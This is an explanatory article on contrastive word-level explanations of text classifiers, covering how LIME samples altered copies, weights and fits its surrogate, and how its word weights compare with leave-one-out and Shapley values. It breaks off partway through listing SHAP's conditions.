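# Contrastive word-level explanations of text classifier decisions with LIME and similar tools

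## What a local explanation of a text classifier explains

A word-level explanation of a text classifier lists the words in one document, each with a signed number for its effect on a label's score. The best-known tool for making such lists is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME's many variants, reports that more than 21,000 papers had cited the 2016 paper by January 2025. A contrastive explanation compares two labels, so its numbers bear on why the classifier returned "positive" rather than "negative".

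### From a text to a set of probabilities

A text classifier takes a document and returns a score or probability for each of a fixed set of labels. Examples include spam filters, language detectors, and sentiment classifiers that sort reviews into favourable and unfavourable. Most text classifiers learn from documents that people have labelled.

Given the invented film review "The plot is thin but the acting is superb", a classifier with the labels positive, neutral and negative might return the scores 0.63, 0.14 and 0.23. The program around it picks the largest score and labels the review positive. The scores don't show how the remarks about the plot and the acting affected the result.

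The probabilities come from an earlier set of numbers. For each label the classifier computes a logit, a raw score that can take any value, negative ones included. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all:

softmax(zᵢ) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

| Label | Logit z | exp(z) | Probability |
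|---|---|---|---|
| positive | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.63 |
| neutral | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.14 |
| negative | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.23 |
| sum | | 11.76 | 1.00 |

The label probabilities share a denominator, so raising one label's logit lowers the probabilities of the others. If the logit for "negative" rises from 1.0 to 2.0 and the other two logits stay the same, the probability of "positive" drops from 0.63 to 0.45. A word can therefore lower the probability of "positive" just by raising the logit for "negative". This is easy to forget when reading LIME's word weights, which normally measure effects on the probability.

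With only two labels, a single logit is enough, and the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), replaces softmax. In a worked example from *Logistic Regression and Text Classification* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a film review with a logit of 0.833 gets a probability of 0.70 for "positive" and 0.30 for "negative". Some classifiers apply a separate sigmoid to every label, so the probabilities need not sum to 1. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) uses a classifier of this kind. Its input is the facts of a case before the European Court of Human Rights, and it gives each of ten articles of the human rights convention its own probability, so one case can score high on several articles.

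### Classifiers with readable weights, and the rest

This arithmetic requires the text to be represented as numbers. The simplest representation is the bag of words, a count of how often each vocabulary word occurs in the document. It discards word order, so "The acting is thin but the plot is superb" has the same bag as the review above.

Raw counts give high values to common words like "the". TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) corrects for this by multiplying a word's frequency in the document by a factor for its rarity in the whole collection. Magdy (2025), in lecture slides on document retrieval, uses the factor log₁₀(N / Nⱼ), where N is the number of documents in the collection and Nⱼ is the number that contain word j. In a collection of a million documents, a word found in one document gets 6, a word found in a hundred gets 4, and "the", which is in all of them, gets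 0. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) studies a version that uses log((N + 1) / (Nⱼ + 1)) + 1 and then rescales each document's vector of values to length one. In this version, "the" gets a factor of 1, so it still counts.

A linear classifier built on word counts needs no special tool to explain it. The model has one weight for each pair of word and label (O'Connor, 2024, *Logistic Regression for Text Classification*). For each label, it multiplies each word's weight by the word's count and adds up the products, then picks the label with the highest total. These products are the explanation for a particular review, so nothing has to be estimated. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the presence of exclamation marks has a weight of 3.5 for positive, 3.1 for negative and −5.3 for neutral, which makes it strong evidence of feeling but weak evidence of whether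 that feeling is positive or negative.

Many current classifiers are transformers, the type of neural network behind BERT (a widely used language model from 2018) and its successors. A transformer turns each word or word fragment into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and each layer then recomputes every list from the lists around it. The effect of "thin" on the result therefore depends on the rest of the sentence, including whether it describes a plot or a pizza crust. BERT has roughly 340 million parameters, according to Mardaoui and Garreau, and none of them is the weight of "thin" for the label "positive". Anyone can download BERT and print all its parameters, but a single prediction can take millions of multiplications, and Molnar (2025), in *Methods Overview*, sees no chance of a human following them from input to output.

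### One label on one document

A local explanation shows why the classifier returned "positive" for the film review. It does not show how the classifier works in general or whether "positive" is the right label.

A global explanation describes a classifier's average behaviour over many documents, for instance by shuffling one feature across a whole dataset and measuring how much the error rate grows. The weight table of a linear classifier is also global because it applies to every document. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a feature can be important globally but not locally, or the reverse. "Superb" may be among the most influential words in a classifier's vocabulary but have no bearing on reviews that don't contain it, while a word like "runtime" may change the decision on one review and matter nowhere else. They also suggested showing users a few well-chosen local explanations to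 give them an idea of the whole model, though a classifier can behave quite differently on documents outside that sample.

Whether the label is right depends on what the reviewer meant. Suppose another review reads "Superb. Two hours I will never get back." If the classifier returns "positive" and the explanation ranks "superb" highest, the explanation may be accurate even though the label is wrong. A classifier can also label texts correctly for poor reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues had a newsgroup classifier that was right on 94 percent of held-out posts while relying on words from e-mail headers.

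A local explanation lets people check the evidence behind a prediction against what they already know. In an example from the LIME paper, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The list doesn't establish whether the prediction is right, but a doctor can use it to decide whether to trust the prediction.

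### Probing by deletion

When a classifier's parameters don't show which words mattered, the usual way to find out is to change the text and see how the score changes. Suppose that deleting "superb" from the film review lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.63 to 0.21. Deleting "thin" instead raises it to 0.79, and deleting the first "the" barely changes it. On this evidence, "superb" supports the label, "thin" opposes it and "the" has little effect. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) describes LIME for text as usually working this way, by deleting words and observing how the classifier's confidence shifts. *Interpretation of Black Box NLP Models* (Choudhary, Chatterjee and Saha, 2022) describes the same logic for a wider family of methods, in which a bigger drop in performance means a more important word.

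This requires only the ability to submit texts and read the scores. A model used only for its outputs is a black box, and methods that need only black-box access are model-agnostic. Mardaoui and Garreau credit much of LIME's popularity to this property, since a user who can query the model many times need not know its architecture. The same program can probe a linear classifier, a transformer or a commercial service whose owner publishes nothing about it. It helps a great deal if the service returns probabilities rather than only labels, because most deletions would leave the label unchanged.

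The explanation also doesn't have to use the classifier's own features. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a document by the presence or absence of each word, even when the classifier runs on embeddings, because a person can interpret a missing word but not a shifted embedding.

Deleting words can produce sentences no one would write, such as "The plot is but the acting is superb", and a classifier's scores for them may be a poor guide to how it handles real reviews. Deleting one word at a time can also miss important words when another word in the text has the same effect. If a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", removing either may not change the score, so both would look unimportant. LIME instead deletes random groups of words and fits a simple model to the resulting scores.

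### Who uses word-level explanations

Developers use local explanations for debugging. Molnar recommends looking at explanations for the predictions with the largest errors, to find out whether the document was hard, the model is weak or somebody mislabelled the example. Explanations can also expose leaks in the training data. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis. A model trained on it would perform very well in testing, but an explanation that listed the ID number would reveal the leak. Molnar is more doubtful about using LIME to justify high-stakes decisions to the people they affect, because its word weights are estimates from a second model fitted to the first model's predictions.

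In content moderation, the explanation can go directly to the person who wrote the text. Cheriyan, Savarimuthu and Cranefield (2026), in *Taming the Online Software Engineering Tongue*, built a system for programmers' forums such as Stack Overflow that detects offensive comments, marks the offending words for the commenter and suggests milder wording. It runs LIME with 500 altered copies of each comment and keeps the five words with the most weight. In "you and your stupid java answer", "stupid" has a weight of 0.247, and the next highest is "your" at 0.014. The system rescales the five weights to run from 0 to 1 and replaces every word above 0.5, which here is only "stupid". Because the top word always gets 1 after rescaling, the system always flags at least one word, even when a comment is offensive as a whole but contains no single offensive word. Thirty people tried the system and found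 it easy to use, but they were judging the whole tool, including its suggestions, so the result can't be credited to the word weights.

Medical text is harder to explain. In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on 467 hospital discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones to predict whether a stay was longer than the median. They ran LIME on 20 summaries. Removing the one or two words LIME ranked highest cut the classifier's confidence sharply, far more than removing random words did, so LIME had found words that the classifier relied on. After the third or fourth word, further removals made little difference. The words that appeared most often in the 20 explanations included "no", "and", "Your" and stray underscores, which are of little use to a doctor.

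Miok and colleagues also wrote an artificial patient note and had LIME make 500 altered copies. The classifier gave 86 of them a probability above 0.75 for a long stay, including a barely readable copy without "chest", "dyspnea" and "troponin". They consider this a fundamental flaw of deletion-based methods. The result is troubling, but the count alone doesn't show that the word weights were wrong, because a classifier that depends on a few words should keep giving a high probability as long as those words remain.

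Clinicians may not want word lists. In *CHiRPE*, Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on 943 interview transcripts to detect a high risk of psychosis, and explained the predictions with SHAP. SHAP is a relative of LIME that uses a rule from game theory to divide the credit for a prediction among the words. Twenty-eight clinical experts rated several explanation formats for interpretability on a five-point scale. Plots of single words scored lowest, at 2.18. A one-sentence summary scored 4.25, and a chart of symptoms with a short narrative scored 4.32. The experts' ratings of how well each format matched their clinical intuition showed the same pattern.

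Ratings of that last kind measure plausibility, the degree to which an explanation looks right to people. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the classifier relied on, and experts cannot establish it by reading the explanation. El Kacemi and colleagues warn that in law an explanation can look principled and still conceal biased or arbitrary reasoning. In their experiment, adding a penalty during training left the accuracy of the human-rights classifier unchanged, but the words SHAP ranked highest, taken alone, reproduced its predictions less well. The same tool can therefore give less faithful explanations for one classifier than for another that is equally accurate.

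Stability is the degree to which an explanation stays the same across repeated runs, changed settings or near-identical texts. LIME randomly chooses which words to delete, so two runs on the same discharge summary can rank the words differently. Knab and colleagues note that a user who sees this cannot tell whether LIME or the classifier is at fault.

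## How LIME computes a weight for each word

LIME's word weights are regression coefficients. The program makes thousands of copies of one document, removing random words from each, and collects the classifier's score for every copy. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the score from the words still present. The coefficient of a word such as "superb" is the weight the user sees. Ribeiro and colleagues' general description of LIME leaves several choices open, including the distance measure and the type of surrogate model. The default settings below come from their Python package, lime, which specifies these choices for text.

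### Altered copies of one document

The program first lists the d distinct words in the document. The review "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" has nine words but, ignoring capitals, d is 7 because "the" and "is" each occur twice.

To make each altered copy, LIME draws a number s from 1 to d, all equally likely. It picks s of the distinct words at random and deletes every occurrence of each, so deleting "is" removes it from both places. It makes 5,000 copies this way by default and sends each one to the classifier. For each copy, it records the score for the label being explained and a row of d zeros and ones, with a 1 for each word still present. The regression uses only these rows and scores.

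Five copies of the review might look like this. The scores are invented, and the last column comes from a formula explained below.

| Text sent to the classifier | Distinct words deleted | Score for "positive" | Sample weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plot is thin but the acting is | 1 | 0.21 | 0.96 |
| The plot is but the acting is superb | 1 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| plot is thin is superb | 3 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
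| The but the superb | 4 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| acting | 6 | 0.48 | 0.05 |

There are only 127 ways to delete at least one of this review's seven words, so the 5,000 copies include many repeats. About one in seven copies is empty. A review with thirty distinct words has more than a billion possible copies, and LIME randomly samples only a tiny fraction of them.

By default, LIME deletes all occurrences of a word together, so "is" gets a single weight for both places. An option in the package gives each position its own weight and replaces deleted words with a placeholder, UNKWORDZ. According to the documentation, this option is only for classifiers that use word order. Transformers such as BERT use word order, which is a reason to choose this option when explaining them.

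The running time depends on the number of copies and the speed of the classifier, not on the amount of training data. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues explained one prediction of a random forest (a classifier that averages many decision trees) with 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction by a large image network took about ten minutes.

### How much each copy counts

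LIME gives each copy of the review a sample weight between 0 and 1. A copy missing one word gets a higher weight than a copy missing six, because it is more informative about the original review. These sample weights are separate from the word weights that LIME outputs.

The sample weight depends on the cosine distance between the copy's row of zeros and ones and the original's row, which is all ones. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two rows of numbers. For a copy that has lost s of its d distinct words, the cosine works out at √(1 − s/d), so the sample weight is

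π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / (2ν²))

The bandwidth ν controls how fast a copy loses influence as more words are removed. The default is 0.25, which is set as 25 in the package because the code multiplies the distance by 100. For a copy that has lost half its words, √0.5 is 0.707, so the distance is 0.293 and its square is 0.086. Dividing that square by 2 × 0.25², or 0.125, gives 0.686, and exp(−0.686) is about 0.50.

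| Share of distinct words deleted | Sample weight at ν = 0.25 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.98 |
| 25% | 0.87 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.14 |
| 90% | 0.02 |

Mardaoui and Garreau point out that only the number of deleted words matters here. A copy without "superb" counts as much as a copy without "but", although the first has lost far more of the review's meaning.

The text version of LIME is only loosely "local", which is what the L stands for. For each copy, LIME removes s of the document's d distinct words, with s drawn evenly from 1 to d. The average copy therefore loses slightly more than half of its distinct words, and only about one copy in ten keeps 90 percent or more. The sample weights favour copies closer to the original, but in a long document the weighted average loss is still about 30 percent.

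The tutorial for eli5's *TextExplainer*, a second implementation of LIME, shows one of these copies. The original is a three-sentence newsgroup message about kidney stones, and the copy begins "As my kidney, isn' any can". Knab and colleagues list locality among LIME's known weaknesses, because the copies may not represent the classifier's behaviour near the document.

Staying closer to the original can also cause problems, because small changes may not change the classifier's output at all. The eli5 tutorial uses a classifier based on fragments of words and makes copies that differ from the original by at most three characters. The surrogate then predicted the classifier's top label almost perfectly but predicted the classifier's probabilities badly. Nearly all the copies were still obviously about medicine, so the surrogate had learned little about what would change the score.

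The bandwidth determines the compromise, and Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth. They find the default unsatisfactory, partly because a different value can change a word's weight and in extreme cases turn it from negative to positive.

### Fitting the surrogate

Ribeiro and colleagues state the goal in a general form:

explanation of x = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

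Here x is the document, f is the classifier's score for one label, and g is a member of G, a family of simple models. The fidelity loss L measures how badly g reproduces f on copies near x, with each copy weighted by πₓ. Ω measures the complexity of g. Minimising the sum favours a surrogate that matches the classifier well near this document and is still simple enough to read.

The family could consist of decision trees, with Ω as the depth of the tree. The eli5 tutorial fits a two-level tree to the kidney stones message, and the tree uses only the words "kidney" and "pain". For text, though, Ribeiro and colleagues chose linear models and a squared loss:

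L = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum has one term for each altered copy z, whose row of zeros and ones is z′. Each term is the squared difference between the classifier's score for z and the surrogate's prediction from z′, multiplied by the copy's sample weight. An error on a copy missing a tenth of its words therefore adds about forty times as much to the sum as the same error on a copy missing nine tenths.

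The package fits the linear model by ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large coefficients. In Mardaoui and Garreau's notation, it finds the coefficients β that minimise

Σᵢ πᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼzᵢⱼ)² + λ‖β‖²

The score of copy i is yᵢ, and zᵢⱼ is 1 if the copy contains word j and 0 if not. The intercept β₀ is the surrogate's prediction for a text with no words left. The other coefficients are the word weights, and the surrogate's prediction for any copy is β₀ plus the weights of the words it contains. The last term is λ times the sum of the squared coefficients, with λ = 1 by default.

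This penalty usually makes little difference, because the first term grows with the number of copies (5,000) while the penalty grows with the number of distinct words (often a few dozen). Mardaoui and Garreau therefore set λ to zero in their analysis. With a very small bandwidth, most sample weights are close to zero, which shrinks the first term, and they suspect that the penalty then pulls the word weights noticeably towards zero.

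The eli5 and lime packages use different scales. According to the eli5 documentation, its surrogate for a probabilistic classifier is also a classifier. By default this is a logistic regression, so its coefficients add up to a logit. The lime package fits the probabilities directly. A contribution of 5.9 is therefore normal in eli5, but it could not be a change in probability, which can't exceed 1.

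A linear surrogate can also fit badly. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the document. They suggest measuring the fit on the altered copies and showing it to the user. The lime package returns R², the share of the variation in the scores that the surrogate accounts for, and the surrogate's prediction for the original document. If that prediction is 0.40 and the classifier's own score is 0.63, the word weights are not very trustworthy.

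The eli5 tutorial measures how closely the surrogate matches the classifier on copies that weren't used to train the surrogate. For the kidney stones message, the two models had the same top label on nearly 99 percent of these copies, with closer copies counted more heavily. The tutorial then replaces the classifier with an artificial one that returns "medicine" if the text contains "medication" or has an odd number of characters. The surrogate captured the effect of "medication" but could not represent length, and agreement fell to 79 percent. Adding a feature for whether the length was odd or even raised agreement to 100 percent.

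So although a low score is a useful warning, a high score is weaker evidence that the surrogate matches the classifier. On the classifier that uses fragments of words, a surrogate built on whole words still scored 92 percent. The copies were missing only whole words, so they could not show how the classifier treats parts of a word.

### Choosing which words to show

A discharge summary may contain several hundred distinct words, and an explanation that weighted all of them would be hard to read. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore limit the explanation to K words by making Ω infinite for any surrogate with more than K non-zero coefficients. Finding the best K words exactly would mean comparing every possible set of that size, which is impractical, so they use an approximation they call K-LASSO.

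Lasso is a form of linear regression that penalises the absolute size of the coefficients, which makes many of them exactly zero. When the penalty is heavy enough, every word's coefficient is zero. As the penalty decreases, words gain nonzero coefficients, and LIME uses the resulting sequence of models to select K words. It then fits an ordinary least-squares regression, which has no penalty, on those K words to get their final weights.

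The software does something else by default. Its setting for feature selection is "auto", which picks one of two methods according to how many words the user asks for:

| | Selection method | Final weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 paper | lasso path | least squares |
| Package, up to 6 words | forward selection | ridge regression |
| Package, more than 6 words | highest weights | ridge regression |

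Forward selection adds one word at a time, which becomes slow when the user wants many words. According to the manual for the R version of lime, it judges each addition by the quality of a ridge regression. The highest-weights method fits one ridge regression on all the words and keeps those with the largest absolute coefficients. Because the package shows ten words by default, it uses highest weights unless the user changes the settings. Lasso is still available as an option. Results reported as using "LIME with default settings" therefore probably don't come from the selection procedure described in the 2016 article.

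Asking LIME for six words instead of ten can also change the weights of the words that remain. LIME's copies range from nearly complete to nearly empty, so a copy that contains one word is more likely than a copy without it to contain any other. If the final regression leaves out a word that raises the score, it attributes some of that word's effect to the words it keeps.

### What the weights settle on

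LIME estimates each word's weight from 5,000 random copies. Mardaoui and Garreau derived the fixed values that these weights approach as the number of copies grows, although their proof requires far more copies than anyone would run. They analysed the package's default method for text as of October 2020, but without feature selection, so every word keeps its coefficient. Their analysis covers classifiers that take TF-IDF values as input and have bounded scores, such as probabilities.

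The limiting weight of word j is

βⱼ = (1/c) · { σ₁E[πf] + σ₂E[πzⱼf] + σ₃ Σₖ≠ⱼ E[πzₖf] }

E is the average over all the copies LIME could draw, and f is the classifier's score for a copy. The constants c, σ₁, σ₂ and σ₃ depend only on the number of distinct words and the bandwidth. The formula averages the classifier's weighted score over all copies, over the copies that keep word j, and, for each other word, over the copies that keep that word.

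The formula becomes easier to read when the bandwidth is very large, so that all copies count equally. For a long document it is then approximately

βⱼ ≈ 3 × (average score when word j is present − typical average score when some other word is present)

The "typical average" is the mean of these averages over all words in the document. A word therefore gets a high weight if the classifier tends to give higher scores to copies that contain it than to copies that contain other words.

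To see where the 3 comes from, suppose a classifier returns 1 if "superb" is present and 0 otherwise. Copies that contain "superb" have an average score of 1. In a long document, a given word remains in half of all copies, but in two thirds of the copies that contain another given word, because those copies have usually had fewer words removed. The average score of the copies that contain "plot" is therefore 2/3, as it is for every other word except "superb". The weight of "superb" is 3 × (1 − 2/3) = 1, and the weight of "plot" is 3 × (2/3 − 2/3) = 0. Mardaoui and Garreau's full formula also gives exactly 1 and 0 for this kind of classifier, whatever the bandwidth. If a classifier always returns the same score, the formula gives every word a weight of zero.

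The limiting weights are also linear in the classifier. If a classifier's score is the sum of two other scores, f + g, then each word's weight is the sum of its weights for f and for g:

β(f + g) = β(f) + β(g)

A random forest averages the outputs of many trees, so its LIME explanation is the average of the trees' explanations. Similarly, the explanation of the difference between two outputs is the difference between their explanations, which is useful for comparing two labels. When Mardaoui and Garreau added two random forests together, the explanation of the sum matched the sum of the explanations apart from sampling noise. With feature selection on, the two can differ, because LIME may keep different words for each model and for their sum.

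### Rules, trees and linear models

These formulas let readers check whether LIME finds the words that matter to a simple classifier, because anyone can see which words those are. This test is impossible with a large transformer.

Mardaoui and Garreau take a small decision tree for restaurant reviews. It returns 1 if the review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything", and 0 otherwise. Writing each word as 1 when present and 0 when absent, the tree is

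food + (1 − food) × about × everything

which multiplies out to

food + about × everything − food × about × everything

This is a sum of rules, each of which returns 1 only if all its words are present. Because LIME's weights are linear in the classifier, we can calculate them one rule at a time and add them. For long documents and a large bandwidth, Mardaoui and Garreau's formula gives a weight of 1 to the word in a one-word rule, 0.5 to each word in a two-word rule and 0.3 to each word in a three-word rule. "Food" therefore gets 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, while "about" and "everything" each get 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. At the default bandwidth, the weight of "food" drops to about 0.57 and the other two hardly change.

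If a review contains all three words, the tree still returns 1 when only one of them is deleted, so deleting one word at a time would not have shown their effect. The tree returns 0 only for copies that are missing "food" and at least one of "about" and "everything".

Mardaoui and Garreau ran LIME 100 times to explain a decision tree's prediction for a Yelp review with 35 distinct words, using default settings except for feature selection. The weights clustered around the values their formula predicts, and words the tree does not use had weights near zero. "Food", which the tree checks first, had the largest weight. In a larger tree, a word that appeared in several rules gained weight from each of them.

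A reader can tell from the weights which words matter, but not how the classifier combines them. A classifier that adds 0.7 for "food", 0.2 for "about" and 0.2 for "everything" would get the same three weights as the tree does at a large bandwidth. In that classifier "about" has an effect on its own, while in the tree it has an effect only when "everything" is present and "food" is missing.

There is also no general proof that a word the classifier ignores gets a weight of zero. Garreau and von Luxburg showed earlier that this holds for LIME on tables of numbers, but Mardaoui and Garreau could not establish it for text. For example, if a text has ten distinct words, the bandwidth is large and the classifier returns 1 only when two particular words are both present, their formula gives each of those two words a weight of about 0.49 and each of the other eight about −0.01. This error shrinks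 as the text gets longer, but a tiny weight is not evidence that the classifier used the word.

Linear models provide a stricter test, since the correct answer is a number for each word, namely its coefficient times its TF-IDF value. For a large bandwidth, and provided no single word dominates the document, Mardaoui and Garreau find that

LIME weight ≈ 1.36 × coefficient × TF-IDF value

If "superb" has a coefficient of 2.0 and a TF-IDF value of 0.4, it contributes 0.8 to the score and gets a LIME weight of about 1.09. LIME overstates every word's contribution by the same factor of 1.36, so it still gets the words' ranking and relative sizes right.

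The overstatement comes from rescaling each document's TF-IDF values to length one, so when LIME deletes some words, the values of the remaining words rise. In the copies that contain "superb", its value averages about 1.22 times the original, so its presence makes more difference there than in the full review.

In 100 runs on a review with 29 distinct words, the approximation agreed well with LIME's output, even though its derivation assumes an infinite bandwidth and the runs used the default. At a bandwidth of 0.05, it was less accurate and predicted weights that were too large.

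The result applies to a score that is linear in the TF-IDF values. The logit of a logistic regression is such a score, but LIME normally works with the probability, which is a nonlinear (sigmoid) function of the logit. A word that adds 1 to the logit can raise the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, or from 0.95 to 0.98. The factor of 1.36 therefore doesn't carry over to logistic regression's probabilities, although the general formula still applies to them.

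### A classifier with attention

Mardaoui and Garreau's results for simple models don't cover transformers, which let words affect one another through attention. Attention gives each word a share of influence, and the shares add up to 1. The network multiplies each word's share by the word's value, a list of numbers representing it, and adds up the results. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, applied the large-bandwidth formula to a small classifier with one layer of attention. In their version of LIME, a placeholder token replaces each deleted word.

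Lopardo and colleagues find that, for long documents, a word's weight is roughly proportional to the word's contribution to the classifier's score minus the contribution of the placeholder in the same position. Each contribution is an attention share multiplied by a value, after the classifier's final layer has converted it into part of the score. A word that the classifier treats much like the placeholder therefore gets a weight near zero, and they conclude that the placeholder needs to be chosen with care.

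LIME has an advantage over attention shares, which many people have used as explanations. Attention shares are never negative, so they cannot show that a word counts against a label. They also leave out the final layer, so a word can have a large attention share and no effect on the score if that layer cancels its contribution. LIME queries the whole classifier, so its weights reflect the cancellation.

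Lopardo and colleagues compared their formula with five runs of LIME, using default settings, on a negative review of 99 tokens and found a close match. The derivation assumes that no word occurs twice, but the formula also matched LIME closely on reviews with some repeated words. Their classifier has a single layer and lacks the additional non-linear steps that a model like BERT applies between its many layers. They warn that approximation errors could build up across the layers of a deeper network.

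## What it means for a word to support or oppose a label

A word supports a label if its weight for that label's score is positive, and opposes the label if its weight is negative. The sign depends on the word, the document, the score that the method explains, and how the method removes words and combines the results.

### One word, different signs

Classifiers can respond to the same word differently in different sentences. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, erased single words from film-review sentences and measured the change in the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability) of the correct label. A negative score meant the classifier did better without the word. "Skip" scored −0.83 in the favourable sentence "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", and "bonehead" scored −0.82 in "the smartest bonehead comedy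 of the summer".

The effect of "not" also depends on the sentence. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) shows a LIME explanation in which "not" supports "positive" in "This movie is not bad". "Not" does not support "positive" when it comes before "good", though a reader who saw only the first explanation might expect it to.

The sign also depends on which label's score the method explains. Li and colleagues used the correct label, while LIME users usually pick the label that the classifier chose. If a classifier wrongly calls the "skip work" sentence negative, "skip" opposes the correct label and supports the chosen one. Such errors were common in Li and colleagues' experiment, where the best of three classifiers correctly labeled 52.6 percent of sentences on a five-point scale.

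Even for a single label, whether a word counts as supporting or opposing it can depend on whether the effect is measured in probabilities or logits. Suppose that, in a two-label classifier, adding a word to one altered copy raises the label's probability from 0.45 to 0.55, and adding it to another lowers the probability from 0.07 to 0.01. The average change is +0.02 in probability but −0.80 in the logit, because the logit changes much faster when the probability is near 0 or 1.

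To remove a word, LIME normally deletes it, but other methods replace it. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) examined a method that uses BERT to fill the gap with likely words. If a word is easy to guess, BERT mostly puts the same word back, so the score hardly changes and the word gets a weight near zero, however much the classifier relies on it. If the replacement is a fixed placeholder that the classifier treats as favourable to the label, the formula of Lopardo and colleagues implies that a neutral word can appear to oppose the label.

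### Two labels, opposite signs

If a classifier has only two labels and their probabilities sum to 1, the weights for one label are the weights for the other with the signs reversed. Suppose the surrogate for "positive" is

P(positive) ≈ β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼzⱼ

where zⱼ is 1 if word j is present and 0 if not. The probability of "negative" is 1 minus the probability of "positive" in every altered copy, so its surrogate is

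P(negative) ≈ (1 − β₀) − Σⱼ βⱼzⱼ

A word with a weight of 0.15 for "positive" therefore has a weight of −0.15 for "negative", so explaining the second label adds no information. The weights are exact opposites if both regressions use the same copies and the same words. Two separate runs of LIME will give slightly different weights because they draw different copies.

When a classifier has two labels whose probabilities sum to one, a word that opposes one label supports the other. With three or more labels, a word that opposes "positive" may support "negative", "neutral" or both, so Ribeiro and colleagues had LIME explain each label separately. If each label has its own sigmoid, a word can oppose one label without supporting any other.

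### "Not good film"

Two reasonable methods can give a word opposite signs even when they explain the same score of the same document and remove words in the same way. Take the phrase "not good film" and a classifier with the labels positive and negative. Suppose that "film" has no effect, and that the other two words give these invented scores:

| Words present, with or without "film" | Probability of "positive" |
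|---|---|
| neither "not" nor "good" | 0.5 |
| "good" only | 0.9 |
| "not" only | 0.3 |
| both | 0.2 |

Leave-one-out deletion is the simplest way to give each word a weight. It subtracts the score without the word from the score of the full text:

weight of word i = f(full text) − f(text without word i)

For "good" the difference is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.10, for "not" it is 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.70, and for "film" it is zero. Both "not" and "good" oppose the label "positive".

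If we now fit a linear surrogate to all eight subsets of the three words, weighting them equally, a word's coefficient is the average score of the four subsets that contain it minus the average score of the four that don't. For "good" this is 0.55 − 0.40 = +0.15, and for "not" it is 0.25 − 0.70 = −0.45. "Film" again gets zero, but "good" now supports the label.

Both signs are correct. Removing "good" from this phrase raises the probability of "positive" from 0.2 to 0.3, so "good" lowers the score in the full phrase. The linear fit also includes the subsets without "not", where adding "good" raises the score by 0.4, which outweighs the drop of 0.1 in the subsets with "not". Someone editing the phrase needs the leave-one-out number, while the average shows whether the classifier generally treats "good" as praise across the shortened versions of the phrase.

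*Explaining by Removing* (2020), which describes 26 explanation methods in a common framework, shows that the same regression can produce the weights from both methods. If the regression counts only the full text and the copies missing one word, its coefficients are the leave-one-out weights. If it counts all subsets equally, they are Banzhaf values, which come from the study of voting power. If the regression gradually counted nearly complete copies more heavily, the weight of "good" would fall from +0.15 through zero to −0.10.

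LIME's bandwidth shifts the emphasis in a similar way. This may be why Mardaoui and Garreau saw the weight of "came" in one review change from negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 to positive above 0.2.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its players. For text, the players are the words. Start with no words, add them one at a time, and credit each word with the change in score when it arrives. Then repeat this for every possible order and average the credits. "Not good film" has six orders:

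| Order of arrival | Credit to "not" | Credit to "good" | Credit to "film" |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, good, film | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0 |
| not, film, good | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0 |
| film, not, good | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0 |
| good, not, film | −0.7 | +0.4 | 0 |
| good, film, not | −0.7 | +0.4 | 0 |
| film, good, not | −0.7 | +0.4 | 0 |
| Average | −0.45 | +0.15 | 0 |

In the first row, "not" lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.3 and "good" then lowers it to 0.2. In the fourth row, "good" raises the score from 0.5 to 0.9 and "not" then lowers it to 0.2. The three averages add up to −0.30, which is the full phrase's score (0.2) minus the empty text's score (0.5).

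The general formula groups the orders by which words arrive before word i:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

In this formula, d is the number of words, S runs over all sets of the other words, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i. For "good", the sets with "not" and the sets without it each have a combined share of one half, so the result is ½ × 0.4 + ½ × (−0.1) = 0.15.

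The Shapley values here equal the weights from the linear fit because only two words affect each other. With three such words, the results can differ. Suppose a classifier returns 1 for a three-word text and 0 if any word is missing. Leave-one-out gives each word a weight of 1, the equal-weight fit gives each 1/4, and Shapley gives each 1/3. Only the Shapley values add up to the actual difference in score, which is 1.

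Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) on this idea. They showed that, among explanations that add up one number per input, only Shapley values meet three conditions:

- Local accuracy: the weights plus a base score equal the classifier's score for the document.
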